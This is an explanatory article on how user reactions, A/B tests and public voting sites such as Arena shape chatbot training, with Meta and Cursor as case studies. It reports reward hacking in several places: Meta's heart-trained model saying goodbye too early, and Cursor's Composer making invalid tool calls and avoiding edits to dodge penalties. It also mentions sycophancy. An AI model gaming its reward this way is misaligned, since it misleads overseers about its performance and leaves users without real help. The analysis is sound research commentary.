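Meta has published the kind of comparison that is missing for GPT-4o. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how strongly training rewarded answers likely to earn a heart emoji, then tested all three on live users of Meta AI, the company's chatbot. A second Meta team and Cursor have described how people's reactions to a live product shaped its next model. None of the three accounts involves training on users' side-by-side choices, but they include figures that OpenAI and xAI left out of their own accounts, including some for models that went wrong.

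### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1 per cent of replies get one. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after starting. When the share of first-day replies that a user gave hearts to was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of staying were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-ups. These are only correlations, since someone who already likes a chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

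The team then trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts. A random sample of that size would have contained only about 1,000 replies with hearts, so the team deliberately included more. The model was trained to predict whether the user had added a heart to a reply, using up to ten earlier turns of the conversation as context. Given one new reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85 per cent of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, since users seldom give hearts to refusals.

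For this reason the team also used two reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. During training, the chat model wrote four answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the chat model learned to give answers like that one more often. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions of the chat model. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

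Meta randomly assigned users to the three models, and each model answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the results of that A/B test with the team's other measurements.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts from users, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
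| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

#### Testing whether the gain was luck

A rate of 0.1 per cent gives the baseline about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, so a 28 per cent gain gives the aggressive model about 1,280. When events are this rare, the variance of a count is roughly equal to the count itself. The standard error of the difference is therefore about:

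√(1,000 + 1,280) ≈ 48

The gap of 280 hearts is 5.9 standard errors. If the two models were equally good at earning hearts, chance would produce a gap that large about four times in a billion. The moderate model's gap of 97 hearts is 2.1 standard errors, a gap that chance would produce about three times in 100. The moderate model's true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent.

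This calculation, like the paper's, treats every prompt as independent. But Meta assigned models by user, not by prompt, and one user can leave many hearts. If the users who left hearts had left two each, the standard errors would be about 1.4 times as large, and the moderate model's gain would no longer be significant. The aggressive model's gain would still be significant if they had left eight each.

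Hearts are also an inefficient way to compare models. Two million prompts produced about 2,280 hearts, and 56 per cent of them went to the aggressive model. By the earlier formula, a side-by-side test would need about 540 comparisons to detect a 56 per cent win rate, although a choice between answers doesn't measure the same thing as a heart.

#### What changed in the answers

The models trained on hearts wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, but their replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

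The team also found reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward without providing what the reward was meant to measure. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive model learned to say goodbye too early. In one conversation it said goodbye turn after turn while the user typed gibberish. Both models trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question as the baseline did.

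The goodbyes account for little of the gain in hearts. They appeared in an extra 2.1 per cent of the aggressive model's replies, and if those replies received hearts at twice the usual rate, the total would rise by only about 2 per cent. Most of the other 26 points probably came from the warmer tone, so the model would still have had a noticeably different personality if Meta had removed every unwanted goodbye.

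Han and colleagues report losses in helpfulness of 4 per cent for the moderate model and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These are falls in a reward model's score, and the test did not ask users how helpful they found the answers. The percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary, but the differences in score are more meaningful. The aggressive model's gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 per cent of the time, and the moderate model's gap of 0.07 implies about 52 per cent. The team thought the moderate model struck a healthy balance. The paper's summary describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, although both scores got worse.

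The paper gives no retention figures for the three groups, so it is unclear whether the extra hearts brought anyone back. The correlation that led the team to choose hearts would predict almost no effect, because a rise in hearts from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent of replies corresponds to an increase of about 0.02 per cent in the odds of staying.

### Using the same reward model to screen releases

The 0.95 correlation across ten model versions suggests that the heart predictor can also be used to assess a candidate before any user sees it. A rising straight line relating each version's average score to its heart rate in the A/B test accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation between versions. With only ten versions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta removed the numbers from the published graph, so outsiders can't see how much the versions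 differed.

Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts, and a predictor that is accurate for such models can fail for one that has learned to exploit its mistakes. The three-model experiment was a small test of this. The moderate and aggressive models had predicted scores 18 and 33 per cent above the baseline's, and hearts from users rose by 9.7 and 28 per cent respectively. The predictor ranked the models correctly but overstated both gains, though chance could explain the errors. Training the models harder to raise their predicted scores might have produced a larger error. Han and colleagues also warn that slow signals such as retention are much harder to predict because they depend less on any particular reply.

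If Meta uses the predictor this way, users who left hearts on old replies help decide the release of models they have never tried.

The team also tested whether a reward model could learn from single ratings instead of comparisons. It took a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers and randomly kept one answer from each pair, labelled 1 if the person had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3 per cent less accurate at predicting choices than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This suggests that a company with plenty of hearts or thumbs could manage without comparisons. However, the test favours single ratings, because every label came from someone who had seen both answers, while a user who clicks on a heart has seen only one.

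### Paid annotators, users' conversations

The other Meta team did train on comparisons, but paid annotators made the choices. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters. Meta tried the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025, one every three to six weeks.

After each release, Meta collected users' conversations with the new version. It filtered out those that failed its privacy and safety checks, removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix so that, for example, at least a tenth of the sample came from the first turn of a conversation and no character accounted for more than 3 per cent. Annotators then read the character's description and the conversation so far, and ranked alternative replies in pairs by how engaging they were. Some also chatted with the characters themselves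 and judged the replies as they went. To keep the reward model from scoring replies higher just for being long or full of emojis, Meta discarded pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis.

So users supplied the conversations and annotators supplied the preferences, much as in OpenAI's Project Lily.

The annotators' rankings trained the main reward model. Meta also built predictors for five user actions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, adding a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down and writing feedback. It used only two, the predictors for continuing and for thumbs-ups, and only to help select training examples. Several models wrote replies to users' prompts, a scoring system chose the best ones, and Meta trained the next version to imitate them. Meta kept both predictors out of reinforcement learning, where the chat model would have had far more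 opportunity to exploit their errors.

Nie and colleagues had found four problems with these predictors:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up for a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- People tend to rate at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so the predictor learns to like them. The team links this to ChatGPT's sycophancy.
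- The share of positive ratings varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can do well just by recognizing the use.
- The predictor pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier, and too little to the latest reply.

Side-by-side choices by users would avoid much of this. Both answers follow the same conversation, so the kind of use, the user's mood and the stage of the chat are identical for both. Their effects on the two scores cancel out when the reward model subtracts one score from the other. The user also has to judge this particular turn, even if one of the answers is only a clarifying question. These advantages may partly explain why a company with many thumbs ratings would still interrupt users with a second answer. Comparisons don't remove the appeal of flattery, because one answer can still be more flattering than the other.

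### Meta's eight live releases

Before the launch, annotators also compared each new version with the previous one by chatting with both. After every turn, the conversation continued from one of the two replies, picked at random, so neither model gained an advantage by steering it.

Each new version won only 50.2 to 52.5 per cent of these comparisons. On the Bradley-Terry scale, these small leads add up to about 0.26 over the five steps from the second version (V2) to the seventh (V7). Over the same period, the characters' win rate against GPT-4o rose from 38.5 to 46.2 per cent, which implies a gain of about 0.32 on the same scale. The two estimates are close, so most of the small wins were probably real.

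After the launch, Meta relied on seven-day A/B tests, typically with 10 per cent of traffic in each group. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a similar test of a model for AI search on the Chinese social platform RedNote. RedNote used a hash function to turn each user ID into a seemingly random number, which determined the user's group. This kept each person on the same version throughout and made the assignment unrelated to their habits. Each group got 10 per cent of live traffic, and the new model did better than the existing one on the main engagement measures.

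Meta's two measures of engagement are breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days in the week on which a user was active, averaged over the whole group. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active. Depth alone can be misleading. Suppose five people send 2 messages a week and five send 20, for an average of 11. If a worse model drives away the five light users, the average among the rest rises to 20, even though the total number of messages falls. Breadth would also fall, which would reveal the problem.

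The table gives the A/B results for each release along with the reward model's win rates over the previous version. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, users' prompts | Reward-model win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
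| V11 | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. Their figures show seven versions improving on each measure but only six improving on both, because V8 lost breadth and V12 lost depth. Four of those six improved on both by statistically significant margins. The team also notes that the new models did not account for all of the product's growth in engagement.

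#### The failure of V12

V12 improved on its predecessor more than any other release did, according to the reward model's scores on users' prompts. If Meta had relied on those scores alone, V12 would have looked like its most successful release.

According to the team, the three later versions respected the 65 per cent limit that it set after V12. But V14 exceeded it, with a win rate of 68.1 per cent on users' prompts, and had the largest gain in breadth of all. V11 also did well at 66.5 per cent. The gap between the two sets of prompts is a better warning sign, at 27 points for V12, 11 for V14 and no more than 6 for the others. But V12 was the only failure, so many rules would fit the results.

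It's also uncertain what V12 had learned to exploit. The paper describes a jump in emoji use, but its table shows emojis in 16.7 per cent of V12's answers to internal prompts, barely more than V11's 15.9 per cent. The jump may have been in the number of emojis per answer, or in answers to users' prompts. Nie and colleagues cite V12's failure as a reason to keep the predictors of user signals out of reinforcement learning. This suggests V12's training may have used them, though the paper doesn't say so.

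A bad result may not have stopped the release either, since the paper lists V12 among the deployed versions. Meta responded to the result by revising the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data to reduce emojis in the next versions.

Recommendation systems can have the same problem. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), a model trained with GRPO improved some of its reward scores but did not significantly increase engagement in a two-week live test. A revised method, which limited training to cases where the reward model seemed reliable, produced significant gains in a later test.

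### How A/B tests changed the training itself

Meta also used A/B tests to decide on methods, including the switch to GRPO described earlier. Users in that test influenced later models without having to rate anything, because they came back on slightly more days with one version than with the other.

In the test, training on recent prompts instead of older ones increased depth by 10.6 per cent and breadth by 1.6 per cent. Meta therefore had a reason to keep collecting new conversations, whether or not users rated them.

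Some of the gains had little to do with preferences. Letting users ask characters for pictures raised breadth by 1.7 per cent in a separate test, about the same as V9's entire gain. In V10, characters began sending pictures unprompted, which the team considers the main reason for that version's improvement. An A/B test of a whole release can't separate the effect of a new feature from that of better training.

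A habit can also spread during training without anyone having preferred it. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so using them couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model was imitating the style of the earlier conversation. Meta now cleans up the prompts as well as checking the reward model.

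Engagement tests can miss declines in other skills. The characters' score on MBPP, a test of basic programming, fell from 70.0 per cent for V8 to 55.8 per cent for V14, while their score on a set of difficult mathematics problems rose slightly. Few people ask an AI character on Instagram to write code, so the annotators and A/B tests were unlikely to detect the decline.

### Cursor's much shorter loop

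Cursor has gone from one version to the next in hours, compared with weeks at Meta. Cursor's first system of this kind was Tab, which predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor quickly learns which suggestions people accept.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

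0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor released an updated model to users, collected their reactions and was ready for the next training step within two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users would have accepted about the same number of suggestions for a given number of requests, and the model had mainly learned when not to make one.

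Cursor later used a similar approach for Composer, its coding agent, with the five-hour cycle described earlier. Jackson and colleagues favour training on live use because a company can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but not the programmer. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits by the model trained this way stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting time by 10.3 per cent. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

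Cursor could release a new version every five hours, or more than 30 a week, which is too many to give each one a seven-day A/B test. Instead, it runs automatic tests before each update. Users' reactions to the current version show how well it works and provide the training signal for the next one, so release testing and training are nearly the same process.

#### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

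Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Tab had the same incentive, since it also earned zero for avoiding a risky attempt, but Cursor intended Tab to behave that way.

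Composer also learned to avoid penalties for bad code by asking clarifying questions instead of writing code. It made fewer and fewer edits until staff noticed and changed the reward. Meta's models had the opposite problem, asking fewer questions when training rewarded hearts. The user reaction a company rewards can therefore affect whether its model asks too many questions or too few.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use, because real users want their work done and react badly to tricks. This is probably true of tricks that users notice and the reward measures. In both of Cursor's examples, though, the reward encouraged the behaviour, and staff had to correct it.

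#### How much live use contributes

Live training is only a small part of how Cursor says it built these models. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of an existing open model, Kimi K2.5, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning on a large set of simulated coding tasks. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) attributes that model's progress to harder tasks, 25 times as many artificial tasks, and written hints about specific mistakes. It doesn't mention the live loop, so Cursor may have stopped using it or simply left it out.

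Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on customer data when the Privacy Mode setting is on. When it is off, Cursor may use prompts, code and "editor actions" for training, which could include accepting or rejecting a suggestion.

### What these results imply for other chatbots

The Meta experiments make the insiders' account of GPT-4o more credible. Han and colleagues changed a chatbot's personality using a reaction that users gave to one reply in a thousand. The training run took one to two days on 256 graphics processors. Given the reported volume of comparisons in ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had enough data and computing power to do something similar. The Meta model also became more appealing without becoming more helpful, which is close to what the insiders reported.

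The size of the effect may not carry over to other chatbots. Hearts are most common in emotional conversations, and Meta's characters exist largely for entertainment and companionship. A chatbot used mainly for work might gain less from a warmer tone, and a user choosing between two answers may pay more attention to accuracy than one adding a heart before leaving. Companies also decide which experiments to publish. Meta and Cursor described failures they had found and fixed, but there may be others they didn't notice or didn't want to discuss.

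Methods can spread when people change jobs or one company buys another. Two of the people who worked on the character model have since moved to OpenAI and one to xAI, according to the affiliations on their paper. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, and Cursor (2026) described Grok 4.6 as an early result of their joint work. Grok's developers therefore have access to the people who built the five-hour loop, but this doesn't show that Grok learns from its users in the same way.

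Even within Meta, one team used predicted hearts directly in reinforcement learning, while the other had a similar predictor and left it out. Evidence that a company collects a signal, or that one of its teams has trained on it, therefore doesn't show which of its products were trained on it.

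## Public voting sites and the labs that use them

Outsiders can learn more about what happens to a side-by-side choice on a public voting site than in ChatGPT or Gemini. The best-known site is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. Arena is now a company, and the labs whose models it ranks are among its customers. These labs use visitors' votes to test models before release and receive some of the data to help improve their models.

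### How votes become a ranking

In Arena's battle mode, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both. Arena then reveals the models' names and draws a new pair for the next prompt, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Only votes made while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In Side by Side mode, visitors choose the two models themselves. Arena collects those votes for research but leaves them out of the ranking.

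Arena converts the votes into Bradley-Terry scores and lists a model once its score is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes. After 1,000 votes against an evenly matched opponent, the margin of error is about 22 Elo points either way, so the order of models next to each other in the ranking may be due to chance.

The ranking also depends on whether the site adjusts the scores for the style of the answers, which Arena calls style control. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a separate and much smaller voting experiment, voters compared a model called NVIDIA Instruct with models that AI systems had trained. Without the adjustment, NVIDIA Instruct led the model trained by Astra by 1,134 points to 1,041. With it, the two were practically level, with NVIDIA Instruct at 1,054 and Astra's model at 1,061.

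### Who pays for the site

By June 2026 Arena had collected 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, and had more than 10 million visitors a month, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. ChatGPT would collect 82 million choices in about nine months at the rate of 300,000 a day assumed earlier.

Visitors use Arena for free. Labs and other businesses pay for AI Evaluations, a service LMArena launched in September 2025. Customers get a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's visitors, guaranteed delivery times, and "representative samples of feedback data" for checking the results. The service's revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million within eight months. In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion and said it had tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*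 (2026), a Chinese news report.

Arena therefore earns money from companies that want to do well in its ranking. It promises to evaluate all models by the same method, whatever its commercial interests. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, launched a competing site called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Its voters come from more than 100 countries and are unpaid but get free use of expensive models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

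### Where a vote can go

An Arena vote counts in the public ranking. It can also help a lab test an unreleased model, appear in a public dataset, or go to a lab for use in improving its models, and the same vote can do several of these.

#### Private tests

A lab can give Arena an unreleased model, which then appears in battles under a codename. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, first appeared as "Nano-Banana". Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, unless the lab withdraws the model sooner. It then gives the lab the results privately and removes the model from the site. The lab may test several variants and doesn't have to release any of them.

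This is a release test, except that the voters are visitors to another company's website. Arena guarantees only that every battle includes at least one public model and that at least 20 per cent of battles are between public models. Up to 80 per cent could therefore include an unreleased model, though the actual share may be much lower.

It isn't clear which of these tests labs pay for. The policy doesn't mention a price, but the paid service covers both public models and those "awaiting release".

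#### Public datasets

Arena publishes some of its votes. One collection contains about 100,000 battles with their conversations, and could be used to train a reward model. Another covers 1.9 million battles but leaves out the prompts, so it is enough to recalculate a ranking but not to train a reward model. Once a dataset is public, Arena has no practical way of knowing everyone who trains on it.

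#### Data for the labs

A lab that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to that model, but it doesn't automatically see the other model's answer or the vote. Even without these, the lab can have annotators or another model judge new answers to the prompts, or use the prompts to decide which subjects need more training data.

Arena also shares further data itself. In its policy of March 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, offered early access to data to companies "who wish to improve their models". Each company could get battles that included its own model's answers. LMSYS might hide the opponent's name, but a company doesn't need the name to train on the data. In June 2025 LMArena told visitors that it gave labs a percentage of the data it collected to help them improve their models from the community's perspective.

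The current policy says that when Arena tests unreleased models, it shares "conversation data" with their developers "to help them improve their models". That data may or may not include votes. An earlier version of LMArena's *FAQ* said that the site shared no personal information, "just the conversation and votes".

### What Arena's terms allow

Arena's *Privacy Policy*, updated in July 2026, explicitly treats votes as user content, which Arena may give to AI developers "for their use in evaluating, improving, and developing their products and services". That wording covers both release testing and training. Arena adds that it does "not necessarily control" what the developers do with the data, and refers visitors to each developer's privacy policy.

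Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) is just as broad. Visitors keep ownership of what they write but give Arena a permanent licence to use and earn money from it. Both Arena and the model providers may use the content to "develop, enhance, evolve and improve" related technology.

Arena promises in its FAQ to remove identifying details from any data it gives to the public or to labs working to improve their models, but its privacy policy also allows it to share "other personal information" with AI developers. The FAQ is probably the better guide to what Arena usually does.

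For someone who cares about training, Arena differs from a single chatbot because one prompt can go to two companies at once, and the visitor doesn't know which two until after voting. Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in ChatGPT also doesn't affect what the same person types into Arena, because that setting belongs to the ChatGPT account.

### Training on Arena's data

In its June 2025 post, LMArena told visitors that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained". It didn't name any models or explain how. LMArena worked closely with the labs and was in a position to know, but it also had an interest in telling unpaid voters that their votes mattered. It could have meant that labs trained on the votes themselves, or that they changed their training after seeing test results.

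*Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure*, investor research by Sacra, reports that Arena used more than five million votes to train its own product, a router called Max. Like the router in GPT-5, Max chooses which model should handle a request.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* includes an experiment by Cohere, a Canadian AI company, on training a chat model with Arena's data. The paper appeared at the end of April 2025, a few weeks after Meta had embarrassed the site's operators.

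### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, one of them, Maverick, did extremely well on the leaderboard. But visitors had voted on "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which wasn't the model that Meta let people download.

In a statement on 8 April, reproduced by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers. It also added the downloadable version to the site to collect votes on it, and promised to revise its rules.

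A developer who chose Maverick because of its ranking would have got a model that those voters had not rated. The episode also shows that Meta had adapted a model to people's preferences before submitting it to a site that ranks models by preference. LMArena didn't say what Meta had trained the model on. Meta may have used Arena votes, but it also had paid annotators and many users of its own.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

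Most of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and others came from universities including Stanford and Princeton. They had noticed that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than the leading commercial models, and asked the organizers why. They then analysed two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers.

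#### Private variants

The team counted unreleased models by recording about 5,800 battles on the site between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their identity. It found 27 private variants from Meta, all just before Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The team found none from academic labs.

If each of Meta's 27 variants had received the 1,000 votes that Arena now treats as a minimum, visitors would have cast 27,000 votes in Meta's private tests. The share of prompts that Cohere collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent when it went from one variant to three.

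The team simulated how much a lab could gain by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. The paper reports this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in a summary of its findings and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. It also describes a real test in which Cohere entered two versions of its Aya-Vision-32B model that it considered about equally good. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine other models between them. The difference is slightly larger than chance would normally produce, so visitors probably did prefer one version, and a company that could test both would know which to release.

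Arena replied that the simulation proved little, because its result depended on how much the team assumed the variants would differ. Arena calculated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes raises the score by only about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. That estimate is plausible. If all 50 variants were equally good, the earlier method shows that luck would raise the winner's score by about 14 points. After another 3,000 votes for the winner, its score across all 6,000 would be only about 7 points too high.

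The two sides were partly measuring different things. Arena's 11 points are luck, which new votes correct, while the simulated gains also include real differences between variants. Arena considers gains from those real differences desirable because they help labs find their best models. But "best" here means most popular with Arena's visitors, and a lab that can afford to build 27 variants is more likely to find a popular one than a lab with a single candidate.

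#### Unequal access to data

The paper estimates each company's share of Arena's data from how many battles its models took part in. OpenAI received 20.4 per cent and Google 19.2 per cent. All proprietary models together received 61.4 per cent. Open-weight models, which people can download, received 29.7 per cent, and fully open-source models 8.9 per cent. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3 per cent.

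Arena objected that the share for open models was 40.9 per cent, and that the paper had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. But the paper counts those in its open-weight group, and its two open groups together received 38.6 per cent. On either count, proprietary models received about 60 per cent of the data. Arena says this is because it shows the best models more often, since visitors want to use them, and big labs have several of them.

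The site had also quietly stopped showing many models. The team counted 205 that hardly appeared, compared with 47 on the official list of retired models. Once a model is retired, its lab gets no new prompts from it, and its score may become outdated as visitors ask about different things. Between April 2023 and January 2025, for instance, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 to 43.5 per cent.

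#### What training on the data achieved

To measure the value of the data, Cohere trained three versions of a model with seven billion parameters. Each version trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, but the share of examples from Arena battles varied. The rest came from Cohere's own collection. Cohere compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, and also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

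| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is where the paper's much-quoted 112 per cent gain comes from. MMLU scores fell slightly, so the training improved the model on the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make but not on everything.

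One reason may be that some of visitors' prompts recur. Cohere had received nearly 200,000 prompts, and 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. By LMArena's figures, about 30 per cent of each month's prompts aren't new, though it has argued that models can't prepare for its test because the other 70 per cent are.

Arena's main objection to this experiment is correct. ArenaHard uses an AI judge, in this case GPT-4o, instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show that a model's score on the live site would rise by the same amount. In response, the paper cites a 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this particular kind of data. Still, the gain is far too large to be chance, and Arena must believe its data helps, since it gives the data to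 labs for that purpose.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the votes. Cohere used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This doesn't require a record of which answer won, and the experiment didn't include a version trained on the same conversations without vote information. Much of the benefit could have come from training on the questions Arena's visitors ask.

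### How the rules changed

Arena rejected the charge that it had an "unstated policy" favouring big labs. It pointed out that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, including some that handle images. But it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules hadn't made this clear.

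The current policy does state it. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models, as the paper recommended. If a lab has tested a model anonymously, Arena marks the model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release. Arena originally planned to do this only when a lab tested more than ten models at once.

Other rules address what happened with Maverick. If a lab wants a score on the leaderboard before its model is generally available, it must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it will release. It has two weeks to release the model and must keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until visitors have evaluated it again.

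The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let a developer choose the system prompt for a public model, and a system prompt can make a model friendlier or more talkative. The current version omits that permission but doesn't forbid the practice.

Arena didn't adopt the paper's two most far-reaching proposals. One was to publish the score of every variant, including those a lab decides not to release. The other was to limit how many variants a lab can test at once, for example to three.

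### What remains hidden

Arena's visitors learn far more about their votes than ChatGPT's users do. They see the name, or at least the codename, of each model they compared. They can look up how the votes affected the ranking of public models, read the code that calculates the scores, and check some of the results against published data. OpenAI has never published a win rate from the comparisons in ChatGPT, and a user who picks an answer there doesn't find out which model wrote it.

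The private side of Arena is much harder to follow. The public sees scores only for the variants a lab releases, so a lab could test 30 and release only one, or none. Arena doesn't publish a list of which conversations and votes it has given to which lab, and it says it doesn't necessarily control what the labs do with them. Willison, who follows the industry closely, was surprised by how much private testing *The Leaderboard Illusion* uncovered.

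Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, proposed that the site release all of its data so that no lab would have an advantage. In its March 2024 policy, LMSYS planned to release only 20 per cent of the votes from time to time, along with the prompts and answers. The current policy promises "portions" of the data without giving a figure. Full publication would give small labs the same material as large ones. However, it would also make it easier for every lab to train for Arena's prompts, and it wouldn't reveal which labs had done so.

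## What user choices reward

A model trained on people's choices learns to write the kinds of answers people choose. People choose accurate answers when they can judge accuracy, but length, layout and agreement with their views also affect their choices. OpenAI and Google haven't published the choices users make in their chatbots, so most of the evidence comes from paid annotators, public votes and experiments.

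### Position, length and layout

Some choices depend only on where an answer appears. Suppose 20 per cent of users always click the left-hand answer, and the rest prefer a candidate model 60 per cent of the time. If the candidate's answer is always on the left, it wins 68 per cent of comparisons. If the company puts it on a random side each time, it wins 58 per cent, because the automatic clicks split evenly. Randomizing replaces the bias with noise, which the company can overcome by collecting more votes.

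Randomizing can't remove a preference for long answers, because the length stays the same on either side of the screen. A regression can estimate this preference by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = (r_A − r_B) + c₁ × (difference in length) + c₂ × (difference in formatting)

Arena's style control fits scores that estimate how models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. When LMSYS introduced it in *Does style matter?* (2024), length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249 per standard deviation of difference, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would therefore win about 56 per cent of comparisons between otherwise equal models, equivalent to a lead of 43 Elo points.

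AI judges can also prefer longer answers. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 model on preferences supplied by GPT-4, then tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where another version of GPT-4 compares answers. The model's win rate rose from 22.6 to 43.2 per cent. With a correction for length, it rose only from 22.9 to 32.2 per cent, so more than half of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

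Correcting for length can also go too far. A longer answer may win because it contains more information, and the regression can't separate the information from the words needed to express it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to infer the tastes of 5,000 ChatGPT users from their past conversations. About half seemed to want expansive answers and 36 per cent concise ones, so a chatbot trained to ignore length would suit neither group particularly well.

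### Agreement with the user

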